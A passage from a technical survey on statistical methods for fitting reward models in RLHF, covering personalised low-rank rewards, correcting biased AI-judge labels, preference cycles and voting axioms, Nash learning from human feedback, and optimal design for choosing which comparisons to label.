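The matrix Θ has a coefficient for every combination of a personal characteristic and a response feature. With 20 characteristics and the 2,048 response features used in the 2025 analysis of PRISM, it would have 40,960 coefficients. Lee and colleagues assume that Θ has low rank, meaning that a few underlying dimensions, such as a taste for technical detail, account for the differences between people. A matrix of this size with rank 3 has only 6,195 free coefficients.

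The reliability model is the rank-one special case, in which everyone weighs the features in the same proportions and only the strength varies. One reward per group is another special case, in which u records only group membership. If the developer won't know who is using the model, they can average the fitted rewards over the characteristics of the expected users, which handles the shift from students to children.

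Lee and colleagues fit the matrix on part of the data, use the rest to estimate its uncertainty, and choose responses cautiously where the reward is uncertain. In simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons, this lost less reward than methods that ignored the low rank. The loss was close to zero at rank one, and the advantage narrowed as the rank rose to five. The method also did better on PersonalLLM, a collection of about 10,400 prompts with answers from eight language models, each scored by ten reward models. However, the researchers simulated the users and their labels from a matrix they had built to have low rank, so the experiment shows that the method can find such a structure, but not that human preferences have it. Two people with the same recorded characteristics also get the same reward, so the model is personal only to the extent that those characteristics predict taste.

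**The reward of the worst-off group** is the target of *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), which argues that a single reward cannot represent diverse preferences and borrows an egalitarian rule from social choice theory. With r_g as the reward of group g, its policy maximises

min over groups g of E[ r_g(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In the table, this selects the answer in between, which neither group likes best but both find acceptable. It protects a minority that averaging could harm for a small gain to everyone else. It can also make the majority much worse off for a tiny gain to a group that is hard to please. *MPO* (2025) reports practical limitations in both this method and a weighted average of several rewards.

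Comparisons do not determine which group is worst off. Adding 100 to the children's reward for every answer changes none of their labels, but it makes the students the worst-off group and the detailed answer the winner. A developer can measure each group's reward relative to its average under the reference policy, so that the worst-off group is the one that gains least from training. This convention is sensible, but choosing it is as much an ethical decision as a statistical one. Reward estimates for small groups are also noisy, so the minimum tends to select a group whose reward has been underestimated.

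### AI annotators as a biased instrument

Language models can label comparisons at a small fraction of the cost of human labelling. Liu and colleagues report results in which these labels match human ones for training on summaries and dialogue. But *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work reporting that AI judges can favour longer answers, answers from models similar to themselves, and whichever answer comes first.

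If an AI judge favours longer answers more than people do, a reward model trained on its labels will overestimate the value of length. More AI labels make this estimate more precise without bringing it closer to what people want. Suppose people prefer the longer answer 60 per cent of the time and an AI judge picks it 70 per cent of the time. With 50,000 AI labels, the estimate will be about 70 per cent, with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. Adding 500 human labels to the same data lowers the estimate by only about 0.1 points.

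The human labels are more useful for measuring the AI judge's bias. The judge labels the same 500 pairs, and the developer subtracts the average difference between its labels and the human ones from the large-sample estimate, which gives 70 − 10 = 60 per cent. If the judge and the people disagree on 12 per cent of these pairs, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.5 points, compared with 2.2 for the human labels alone, so the 500 human labels become as informative as about 1,100. If they disagree on 40 per cent, the standard error is 2.8 points, and the developer would do better to ignore the AI labels.

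The same idea works for a whole reward function. Let m be the predicted difference in reward for a pair, Z the human label and Ẑ the AI label, each 1 if A is the preferred answer and 0 otherwise. The BTL loss is log(1 + exp(m)) − Zm, so replacing a human label with an AI label changes it by (Z − Ẑ)m. The corrected loss is therefore

average AI loss over the large sample + average of (Ẑ − Z)m over the small sample

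Xia and colleagues apply this correction to DPO, computing m from the implicit reward. If different models generated the responses in the two samples, the researchers weight each human-labelled pair by how much more likely it would be in the large sample, so a pair that is twice as likely there counts double.

They also bound how much reward the resulting policy loses compared with the best one. Apart from constants, and for a fixed β, the bound is

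√(C/N) + √(CD/n) + √D · e

where N and n are the numbers of AI and human labels, C measures the flexibility of the policies, D is the rate at which the AI and human labels disagree, and e is the error in the weights. As D falls, fewer human labels are enough. Large weights are a danger in practice, and the theorem excludes them by assuming that the two samples overlap well.

To test the method, Xia and colleagues flipped 40 per cent of the labels in existing datasets at random, then restored the original labels for a fifth of the pairs. On Anthropic's dialogue data, a model trained on this mixture beat the dataset's preferred responses 55.3 per cent of the time, according to an AI judge. With the correction, the figure rose to 67.1 per cent, close to the 68.0 per cent for a model trained on all the original labels. Results on summarisation were similar.

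Random flips are a poor substitute for bias, though. They turn a preference of 90 per cent into one of 58 per cent but never reverse it, whereas a judge biased towards longer answers can reverse many preferences. A more realistic test used a small language model as the biased judge and a larger one in place of the human. The two agreed on 62 per cent of pairs, and the correction raised the win rate from 72.3 to 79.1 per cent. Using the larger model's labels for every pair gave 83.7 per cent. The larger model also judged the results. The researchers did not compare the method with training on the trusted fifth of the labels alone, which might have done as well, judging by the arithmetic above, because disagreement was near 40 per cent.

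The correction also does not settle whose reward to estimate. It moves the estimate towards the preferences of whoever labelled the small sample, so 500 labels from students would remove the judge's bias relative to students but could leave the estimate badly wrong about children's preferences.

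## Preferences that no single score can represent

When annotators disagree, their pooled preferences may not fit any reward function. Suppose A beats B two times in three, B beats C two times in three, and C beats A two times in three. A reward function that matched these majorities would need r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A, which is impossible.

We can still fit the BTL model. If every pair has the same number of comparisons, each response wins half of its comparisons, so the three fitted rewards are equal and every predicted probability is 0.5. More data makes these estimates more precise but does not improve the fit. With about 25 labels on each pair, a developer who checks the pairs separately would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the poor fit.

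The fit also depends on which pairs the developer compares. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and B, the best fit ranks A first, C second and B last. It then predicts that A beats C 59 per cent of the time, but C beats A 67 per cent of the time. If the BTL model were correct, the choice of pairs would affect only the precision of the estimates.

### How consistent people produce a cycle

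Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, illustrate the problem with three groups of equal size.

| Group | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. These two-thirds majorities form a cycle, although nobody's own preferences are circular. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the French mathematician who analysed it in 1785. A separate reward for each group would fit the labels perfectly.

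A single person can also produce a cycle by using different criteria for different pairs. Suppose answer B is slightly more accurate than answer A but longer, and answer C is slightly more accurate than B but longer still. A reader who ignores small differences in accuracy picks the shorter answer, A over B and B over C. But the difference in accuracy between A and C is large enough to notice, so the reader picks C over A. Even a reward function for this reader alone would not fit these choices.

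### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Two conditions describe how far preferences are from a cycle when A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that A beat C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity, which came up earlier as a consequence of having a single score, requires the probability that A beats C to be at least as large as the larger of the other two probabilities. The BTL model implies the strong condition, which implies the weak one.

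If A beats B and B beats C 73 per cent of the time, the possibilities are as follows.

| A beats C | Weak | Strong | BTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 80% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 60% | Yes | No | No |
| 40% | No | No | No |

Only the last row is a cycle. In the third row, a score can still rank the responses in the order that majorities prefer. Thurstone's general law, which gives each response its own variance, can produce a row like the third. If A, B and C have rewards of 1.1, 1 and 0 and variances of 4, 0.5 and 0.5, A beats B 52 per cent of the time and B beats C 84 per cent, but A beats C only 70 per cent. A violation of the strong condition may therefore mean only that people disagree more about some responses than others.

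### How often cycles occur

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward function can match every majority preference if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle, and that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. Their model has at least three annotators, each of whom draws a complete ranking at random, and the weights on the possible rankings stay within fixed bounds. With three annotators, three responses and equal weights, the probability of a cycle is only 1 in 18, but a large set of responses contains many triples that could form one.

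The assumptions make cycles easy to find. Bounded weights give even a useless response some minimum chance of beating an excellent one, however many responses there are, and this is true of few real prompts. A cycle among mediocre responses would also do little harm to a policy that avoids all of them.

There is little evidence on whether people's judgements of language-model responses form cycles. Testing for cycles requires repeated labels on all three pairs among three responses, but many preference datasets contain only two responses and one label per prompt. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that human feedback need not be transitive. Their warning is a reason to test for cycles, but it doesn't measure how often they occur.

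AI judges are easier to test because they can label every pair. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare answers from four sets of three language models to the 805 AlpacaEval instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among the three answers formed cycles on 4 to 8 per cent of instructions, most often when the three models were similar in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's formed cycles on 21 to 23 per cent. Independent coin flips would produce cycles 25 per cent of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's cycles may arise mostly because it could not tell the answers apart. When the researchers averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, they found no cycles among 20 language models. Both judges are old, and newer ones may do better.

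Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven more recent open-weight models. Each model repeatedly compared every pair of 50 items in four tasks, on jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. For each triple, the researchers measured the shortfall from strong stochastic transitivity:

max( 0, max(P(A over B), P(B over C)) − P(A over C) )

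In nearly every combination of model and task, the average shortfall was larger than sampling noise would produce, even with the prompt wording and presentation order fixed. The excess was usually small. On jokes, the task most like judging the quality of a response, it ranged from 1 to 6 percentage points. Some preferences also formed cycles. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

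The researchers explain the violations as a mixture of several consistent orderings within one model, like the three groups above. A mixture of BTL models predicted held-out pairs better than a single BTL model on moral dilemmas and half-lives, but helped little or not at all on jokes and city populations. The researchers acknowledge that correlated noise could look like such a mixture.

Neither study tests the logistic link separately. Doing so would take many labels on triples that satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, because the plausible curves differ so little. Failures of transitivity are easier to detect, and they matter more because changing the curve would not fix them.

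### Axioms from voting theory

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective one, judges a voting rule by the conditions, or axioms, that it satisfies. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of them to reward models:

- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one response to another, it gets the higher reward.
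- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model is able to produce that ranking, the rewards follow it.

"Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback" proves that a linear reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) loss, or any of a broad class of convex losses, can fail both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. The failure of Pareto optimality is more surprising, because this axiom only requires the model to rank one answer above another when every annotator prefers it. Suppose two features measure an answer's detail and accuracy relative to answer C. Two thirds of annotators value both equally, and the other third want less detail and don't care about accuracy.

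| Answer | Detail | Accuracy | Worth to the two thirds | Worth to the one third | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.47 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D (not in the training data) | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.47 |

The larger group ranks the first three answers A, B, C and the smaller group ranks them C, B, A, so the labels for every pair split two to one. The best BTL fit to these labels spaces the rewards evenly. A coefficient of 0.47 on detail is enough to reproduce that spacing, so the coefficient on accuracy is zero. Everyone prefers answer D, which is brief and accurate, to C, but the reward model scores D below C.

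Comparing D with the other answers would correct the mistake here, but Ge and colleagues show that the failure can persist even with complete data. Their example uses responses with nearly identical features. Unanimous votes between two such responses barely affect the coefficients, which still depend mainly on the disputed comparisons.

The proof assumes fixed features, a linear reward and annotators whose preferences are linear in the same features. If the reward model can give each response any value, BTL does satisfy Pareto optimality when all pairs are compared equally often, because a response that everyone prefers to another also has the higher Borda count. It still fails the majority axiom, as in the earlier example where B got the highest reward although a majority preferred A to each alternative. Ge and colleagues propose a rule that satisfies both axioms by ranking responses according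 to how many others each beats by majority, subject to Pareto optimality. They stress that their results are theoretical and do not claim the rule trains better language models.

More flexible reward models do not automatically help. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that Pareto optimality can still fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. For linear rewards, it holds under further assumptions if the differences between paired responses have equal length and are spread evenly over all directions. Real comparisons are far from meeting this condition, but the result suggests that choosing comparisons well can fix some failures without changing the loss. They also point out that large groups of annotators rarely agree unanimously, and consider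 the axiom more relevant when the preferences come from a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

### When each pair has one label

Xiao and colleagues argue that RLHF works well in practice, despite failing such basic axioms, because developers usually collect only one label per pair. They prove that if every pair of responses to a prompt has exactly one label, the BTL fit satisfies pairwise majority consistency and gives the highest reward to the Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other one, if one exists.

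With one label per pair, a response's total wins equal the number of opponents it beats. A Condorcet winner beats every opponent, so it has the most wins and therefore the highest reward.

But the "majority" for each pair in this theorem is a single label. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer A to each of nine alternatives. If a different annotator labels each pair, A will win all nine comparisons only 1 per cent of the time. The theorem guarantees that the rewards reflect the labels in the dataset, which may differ from what most people prefer. It also requires labels on every pair and a separate reward for each response. A real reward model shares its parameters across prompts, so it effectively pools many labels on similar pairs, which probably moves it back towards the Borda count.

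When a pair has several labels, Xiao and colleagues suggest replacing them with the majority label before fitting. If every annotator gives a complete ranking and the rewards are unrestricted, this method satisfies both axioms above and always ranks a Condorcet winner first. However, it gives a majority of 51 per cent the same weight as one of 99 per cent.

### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos et al., 2023) introduced another approach, which replaces the score with a preference model, P(y ≻ y′ | x). The model takes both responses as input and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. These probabilities need not be transitive.

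The win rate of one policy against another is the average of this probability over their responses:

P(π ≻ π′) = E over y ∼ π, y′ ∼ π′ of [ P(y ≻ y′ | x) ]

Nash learning looks for the policy with the highest worst-case win rate against any opponent. When two policies compete, their win rates add up to one, so this is a constant-sum game. Its solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing policy. The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every opponent. According to Hollender and Kraiczy, it coincides with a voting rule called maximal lotteries.

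In the three-response cycle, let a policy choose A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. Its win rate against an opponent that always gives A is

a/2 + b/3 + 2c/3

Because a + b + c = 1, this is at least one half only if c ≥ b. The same calculation against B requires a ≥ c, and against C it requires b ≥ a. All three conditions hold only if a = b = c, so the solution gives each response with probability one third.

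Two-stage RLHF reaches the same policy if the three responses are equally likely under the reference policy and the fitted rewards are exactly equal. If the reference policy instead gives A 80 per cent of the time and B and C 10 per cent each, equal rewards leave that policy unchanged, and a policy that always gives C beats it 62 per cent of the time. In a finite sample, the fitted rewards also differ slightly by chance. With a small β, the RLHF policy then almost always gives the response with the highest fitted reward, and another response beats that one two times in three.

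Nash learning usually includes a KL penalty for each player:

P(π₁ ≻ π₂) − β · KL(π₁ ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π₂ ‖ π_ref)

Player 1 maximises this quantity and player 2 minimises it. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the penalty makes the equilibrium unique. The penalty also limits the damage from errors in the fitted model, as it does in RLHF. According to *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024), the fitted model is accurate only near its training data.

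At each gradient step in training, the current policy and an opponent each generate a response, the preference model compares them, and the policy shifts towards responses that win. This takes more computation than scoring one response at a time. Choosing among 500 responses takes 500 evaluations with a reward model and 124,750 with a preference model that compares every pair. The value of a response also changes as the opponent changes.

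Liu, Long and colleagues give a theoretical argument for Nash learning. Without a KL penalty, its policy mixes several responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner, and under their random-ranking model a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses grows. However, the same theorem means that Nash learning does not protect minorities when there is a Condorcet winner. It then settles on a single response, as RLHF does with a small β, even if that response wins each comparison with only 51 per cent of the votes.

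The equilibrium can also be a strange choice. Suppose A beats B 90 per cent of the time, B beats C 60 per cent of the time and C beats A 60 per cent of the time. The equilibrium chooses C two thirds of the time and A and B one sixth each, even though A wins 65 per cent of the time on average against the other two and C only 50 per cent. C gets most of the weight because it beats A, which would otherwise dominate. A developer who wants a policy that no rival can beat should accept the equilibrium, but one who wants responses that people usually like might reasonably prefer A.

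### The case for a single score

A score that cannot represent every preference may still be the best approximation for a particular purpose. When all pairs are equally common, the BTL reward ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count. That is a sensible target for a chat assistant, whose users see one answer rather than comparing several. In the last example, BTL puts A first.

A score is also easier to estimate. Suppose ten responses of similar quality have 20 labels on each of their 45 pairs. Estimating each pair's probability separately gives a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The BTL model has only nine free parameters, which reduces the typical standard error to 5 points. BTL's predictions are therefore more accurate on average unless the model is wrong by more than about 10 points on a typical pair. A neural preference model also shares information between pairs,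 so its disadvantage would be smaller than that of separate estimates, but it still has to learn a function of two responses instead of one.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues showed that a BTL fit can be useful even when the judge's preferences are not transitive. When they ranked language models by win rate against one fixed opponent, the ranking depended on the choice of opponent. Comparing every pair of models instead, and fitting BTL scores to the results, raised the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 95.0 to 96.4 per cent.

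## Choosing a batch of comparisons by optimal design

Responses are cheap to generate but expensive to label. A developer with 500 prompts and ten responses to each can form 22,500 pairs, but may have the money to label only a thousand. Optimal design is the branch of statistics that deals with choosing which pairs to label. Its methods are used to calculate, before any labels are collected, how precise the estimate from each possible batch would be.

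### What one label is worth

In the linear reward model from earlier, a comparison with feature difference δ adds this matrix to the Fisher information:

p(1 − p) δδᵀ, where p = σ(η·δ)

An informative pair therefore has responses with different features and an outcome that is hard to predict. These properties often conflict, because responses that differ greatly in their features also tend to differ greatly in reward. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give the example of a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, from which we learn little about either player.

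Suppose there are two features, η = (2, 0), and three kinds of pair to choose from.

| Feature difference δ | Reward difference | p | Information from one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0.88 | 0.105, about η₁ |
| (2, 0) | 4 | 0.98 | 0.071, about η₁ |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25, about η₂ |

The pair with the larger contrast, (2, 0), is less informative than (1, 0), because doubling δ multiplies δδᵀ by four but divides p(1 − p) by about six. Choosing pairs only for their uncertain outcomes doesn't work either. A pair with δ = (0.1, 0) has p = 0.55, close to a coin flip, but its information is only 0.0025 because the two responses are nearly the same.

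With 100 labels split evenly between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the information is 5.2 for η₁ and 12.5 for η₂, and the determinant of the information matrix is their product, about 66. Splitting the labels evenly over all three pairs gives slightly more information about η₁ (5.9) but much less about η₂ (8.3), and the determinant falls to about 49.

### Four criteria

To say which design is best, we have to reduce the information matrix to a single number. The usual criteria for doing this are named by letters. The table shows the best division of 100 labels under each one in the example.

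| Criterion | What it minimises | Labels on (1, 0) | Labels on (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Volume of the confidence region for η | 50 | 50 |
| A | Average variance of the coefficients | 61 | 39 |
| E | Variance in the least precisely estimated direction | 70 | 30 |
| G | Largest variance of any candidate's reward difference | 90 | 10 |

None of them puts any labels on (2, 0). The G-criterion still takes into account the prediction for that pair, 2η₁, whose variance is four times that of η₁, so it puts nearly all the labels on η₁.

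Shen and colleagues recommend the D-criterion for reward models because it doesn't require inverting the information matrix, as the A-criterion does, or listing the predictions whose variance should be limited, as the G-criterion does. The D-criterion also suits neural features, whose scales are arbitrary. Changing a feature's units multiplies every design's determinant by the same factor, so the best D-design stays the same, while the best A- and E-designs can change.

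### The Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem

Let sᵢ be the share of the labels that goes to candidate pair i, let bᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) δᵢ, and let d be the number of features. The information per label is then M(s) = Σᵢ sᵢ bᵢbᵢᵀ. Define the leverage of pair i as bᵢᵀ M(s)⁻¹ bᵢ. In 1960 Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that, if the vectors bᵢ span all d dimensions, three conditions are equivalent:

- The shares maximise the determinant of M(s).
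- The shares minimise the largest leverage.
- The largest leverage equals d.

A pair's leverage is the rate at which log det M(s) grows as the pair receives more weight. The average leverage, weighted by each pair's share of the labels, is always d. Moving labels to a pair with leverage above d increases the determinant, and if there is no such pair, the determinant is already at its maximum.

The theorem makes it easy to check a design. With half of the labels on (1, 0) and half on (0, 1), the three pairs in the table have leverages 2, 1.35 and 2. None exceeds d = 2, so the design is D-optimal.

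The theorem makes the D- and G-criteria equivalent in ordinary linear regression, where the leverage has no factor p(1 − p). Under the BTL model, the leverage is the variance of a pair's reward difference multiplied by p(1 − p), so the two criteria can disagree, as they do in the table.

*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) also includes the part of the theorem that guarantees an optimal design with at most d(d + 1)/2 distinct pairs, where d is the number of features, however many candidates there are. This limit is three pairs for two features but more than eight million for 4,096, so it is of little practical use with a large reward model.

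### Finding a good batch

The Frank-Wolfe algorithm finds the optimal shares step by step:

1. Give every candidate pair the same share.
2. Compute M(s) and the leverage of every pair.
3. If the largest leverage is close enough to d, stop.
4. Otherwise, move a fraction of all the labels to the pair with the largest leverage. Choose the fraction that increases the determinant most.
5. Go back to step 2.

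In the example, equal shares give leverages of 1.8 for (1, 0), 1.2 for (2, 0) and 3.0 for (0, 1). The algorithm therefore moves a quarter of the labels from each of the other two comparisons to (0, 1), which makes the shares 25, 25 and 50 per cent. The leverages are now 2.4, 1.6 and 2.0, so the next step moves labels to (1, 0). Over further steps, the share of (2, 0) shrinks towards zero. At the end, the developer multiplies the shares by the budget and rounds up.

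A greedy algorithm instead builds the batch one pair at a time. Let Σ be the inverse of the information collected so far, plus a small prior term that makes the matrix invertible. According to Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, adding a pair increases the log determinant by

log(1 + p(1 − p) δᵀΣδ)

The algorithm adds the pair with the largest gain, updates Σ, and repeats until the batch is full. It doesn't need labels between steps because the predicted probabilities stay fixed within a batch.

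The gain from each new pair falls quickly as similar pairs are added. If p(1 − p) δᵀΣδ = 3, the first pair gains log 4 = 1.39, but an exact copy gains only log 1.75 = 0.56, so the algorithm usually chooses a pair with a different direction next. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies greedy D-optimal selection to batches of trajectories (sequences of actions) so that people can label each batch in parallel.

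Shen and colleagues save time by computing each pair's leverage only once, as if the batch contained the entire pool, and favouring the pairs with the highest leverage. Because Σ is never updated, two identical pairs have the same leverage, and the batch may include both.

### The design depends on the unknown reward

The information in a label depends on p, which depends on η, the quantity we want to estimate from the labels. There are several ways around this problem.

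The simplest approach is to leave out p(1 − p) and maximise the determinant of Σδδᵀ. In the example, this puts half of the labels on (2, 0) and half on (0, 1). With p(1 − p) included, the determinant for this design is about 44, lower than if the labels were split evenly over all three pairs. The D-optimal design would reach the same determinant of about 44 with 82 labels instead of 100.

Leaving out the factor p(1 − p) does less harm when rewards vary little. Scheid and colleagues assume that no two rewards differ by more than 2, which keeps the factor between 0.1 and 0.25. If rewards can differ by as much as 4, the factor can vary 14-fold. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes the factor and points out that designs without it are not guaranteed to be optimal.

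A developer can also label a small random batch, fit a pilot model and use its predicted probabilities. But if the pilot's estimate of η₁ is below about 1.66, the pair (2, 0) will wrongly appear more informative than (1, 0). With ten pilot labels on each of the three pairs, this would happen about one time in five.

A Bayesian design averages the log determinant over a range of plausible coefficients. Suppose η₁ is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The pair (2, 0) is about twice as informative as (1, 0) if η₁ is 1, but less than a quarter as informative if η₁ is 3. The average favours (1, 0) because the logarithm penalises a design that might provide almost no information.

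Finally, the developer can buy the labels in several batches and refit the model after each one, which makes the selection adaptive.

### Ranking many answers with few labels

Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, extend the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem from single pairs to lists of K answers. They leave the probabilities out of the design calculation, so they can compute the whole design in advance. They prove that, under a linear Plackett-Luce model, the largest squared prediction error for any list is at most of order K⁶d²/n after n labelled lists, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

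They also explain why random selection can fail. To adapt their example, suppose 1,999 pairs have the feature difference (1, 0) and one pair has (0, 1). If the developer assigns 1,000 labels to pairs at random, the rare pair gets 0.5 labels on average, and the developer might learn nothing about the second feature. If p(1 − p) is the same for all pairs, the D-optimal design gives the rare pair 500 labels.

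In their experiments, they measured how many pairs of answers each method put in the wrong order, averaged over 100 runs.

| Data | Features | Best competing method | Optimal design, same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 400 questions with 4 answers | 36 | 100 labels | 60 labels |
| Nectar, 2,000 questions with 5 answers | 100 | 500 labels | 150 labels |
| Anthropic, 2,000 questions with 2 answers | 36 | 1,000 labels | 300 labels |

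On the Anthropic data, the design needed about 70 per cent fewer labels than random selection, which was among its closest competitors. Each label here is one ranked list. But the researchers simulated all the rankings from a linear model, using the same features they gave the design. For the two real datasets, they fitted that model's coefficients to the original labels. The savings are therefore what the method can achieve when its assumptions hold, and they might be smaller with human labels.

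The theorem doesn't explain savings of this size. For the Anthropic data, K⁶d²/n is 83 after 1,000 labels, but the assumptions alone limit the squared error to 16.

### A guarantee for the worst prompt

Scheid and colleagues instead measure loss by simple regret. After fitting the reward model, the developer picks the response with the highest estimated reward for each prompt. Simple regret is the largest gap, over all prompts, between the true reward of the best available response and that of the response picked.

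They assume that the reward is linear in known features, and that the feature and coefficient vectors have length at most 1. They prove that with an approximately optimal design and T ≥ d² labels, regret is at most of order d/√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove that every method has regret of at least order d/√T on some problem, so none can guarantee a faster rate, even by choosing each pair after seeing the earlier labels.

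This result is about rates, and its constants are far apart. The factor in front of d/√T is about 30 in the upper bound and 0.0017 in the lower one. With ten features, the upper bound on expected regret drops below 2, the largest regret possible, only after more than 400,000 labels. The paper does not test the design on data.

### Classical designs on a neural reward model

Shen and colleagues tested the approach on neural reward models. They used the output of the network's last hidden layer as the features φ, chose a D-optimal batch using the current model's predicted probabilities, and retrained the whole network after the batch was labeled. One version of their method also counts the information from earlier batches.

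They compared eight selection rules on the two Anthropic datasets that Sun and colleagues had used, again with existing reward models as annotators. The other rules included choosing the most uncertain pairs, choosing the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward, and maximising the determinant without p(1 − p). In each round, the rules picked between 125 and 1,000 pairs from about 20,000 candidates.

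Both D-optimal versions generally ranked test responses more accurately than the other rules and picked better responses in best-of-500 sampling. Their results also varied less between runs. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining worked better. The paper shows these results as learning curves and doesn't report how many labels the method saved.

This is stronger evidence than simulations from a linear model, because the simulated annotators did not follow the reward model's own equation. But they were still not people, and the reward model was a small network on fixed embeddings that can be retrained in minutes. Retraining a full language model after every few hundred labels would take far longer.

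### D-optimal selection for DPO

In 2025, Kveton and colleagues adapted D-optimal design to DPO, which does not need a separate reward model. Their method has a worst-case guarantee on the error in the estimated log odds of each preference, according to *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026).

The version in the Stanford slides assumes that the policy is log-linear in fixed features from its last layer:

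π(y | x) ∝ exp(θ·φ(x, y))

If the reference policy has the same form, the normalising constant cancels because it depends only on the prompt, and the difference in implicit reward between two responses is β(θ − θ_ref)·δ. DPO is then a logistic regression on feature differences, and the D-criterion applies as before, with p computed from the policy's implicit rewards. Under these assumptions, the error in θ shrinks at least as fast as d/√n. In practice, DPO on a language model usually changes the features too, so the batch is optimal only for an approximation to the policy at the time of selection.

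### Fixed features and wrong models

A design can only explore differences that appear in the features. If two answers differ only in a date, which one of them gets wrong, the network may give both nearly the same features. Then δ is close to zero and the pair appears to contain almost no information, even if all annotators would prefer the correct answer. The design would therefore avoid the labels that could train the model to distinguish dates. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on informative embeddings.

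If there are fewer labels than features, the determinant of the information matrix is zero for every batch unless the developer adds a prior or earlier data. The choice of 500 comparisons for a model with 4,096 features therefore depends heavily on the prior.

An optimal design is also poor at revealing that the reward model has the wrong form. Suppose the reward depends only on an answer's length ℓ, from 0 for very short to 1 for very long, and the true reward is 4ℓ(1 − ℓ). Medium answers then have a reward of 1, and both extremes have a reward of 0. If the developer fits a straight line and expects length to matter little, the D-optimal design compares only the shortest answers with the longest. Annotators split evenly, so the fitted slope is zero and the developer wrongly concludes that length doesn't matter.

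Random pairs would also give a slope near zero, but they would reveal the mistake, because annotators would prefer medium answers to very short ones 73 per cent of the time. It therefore makes sense to choose some of the pairs at random and use them to check the model.

Scheid and colleagues note that comparing two good responses with almost the same features is less useful than comparing one of them with a quite different response. Pairs can also be near-duplicates of one another, with similar values of δ. The design treats such pairs as interchangeable, so it may assign dozens of labels to one of them. It is usually better to spread those labels over similar pairs from different prompts, because the peculiarities of a single prompt affect every label collected on it.

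### Information that the policy can use

The D-criterion treats all the coefficients as equally important, but a policy may depend on some far more than others. In the earlier example with 2,000 pairs, the D-optimal design assigned half of its 1,000 labels to a feature that matters for only one pair. Minimising the average variance of the reward difference over all the pairs would give that pair about 22 labels. If the pair concerns the dose of a medicine, 500 labels may be justified, but the developer should choose that deliberately. Mukherjee and colleagues mention this kind of average as an alternative to their worst-case target, but leave it for later work.

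Zhao and Jun object that the D- and G-criteria depend on the width of the intervals for reward differences but ignore their location. An interval from 0.5 to 3.5 shows which response is better because it excludes zero, while the narrower interval from −0.2 to 0.6 does not. Their design therefore minimises the largest ratio, over all pairs, of the standard error of the reward difference to the size of that difference, which directs labels towards near-ties. They prove that the design needs close to the minimum number of labels to order every pair correctly, up to a constant that depends on how large the reward differences can be.

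However, getting every order right can take many labels. If the reward difference for (0, 1) in the original example were 0.1 instead of zero, this design would put more than 99 of the 100 labels on that pair, even though choosing the worse response would lose only 0.1 units of reward. Under a KL penalty, the policy also depends on how large the differences are, so a developer may gain more by measuring η₁ precisely than by resolving a near-tie.

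The candidate pool usually comes from the reference policy, but the optimised policy may favour responses that are rare in that pool. Scheid and colleagues prove a related result for prompts that arrive one at a time. No selection method can guarantee a good choice on the last prompt if every earlier prompt involves only one feature and the last depends entirely on another. A developer can reduce the risk of a mismatch between the pool and the optimised policy by adding responses from best-of-N sampling or a partly trained policy before choosing the batch.

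## Choosing queries and annotators one at a time

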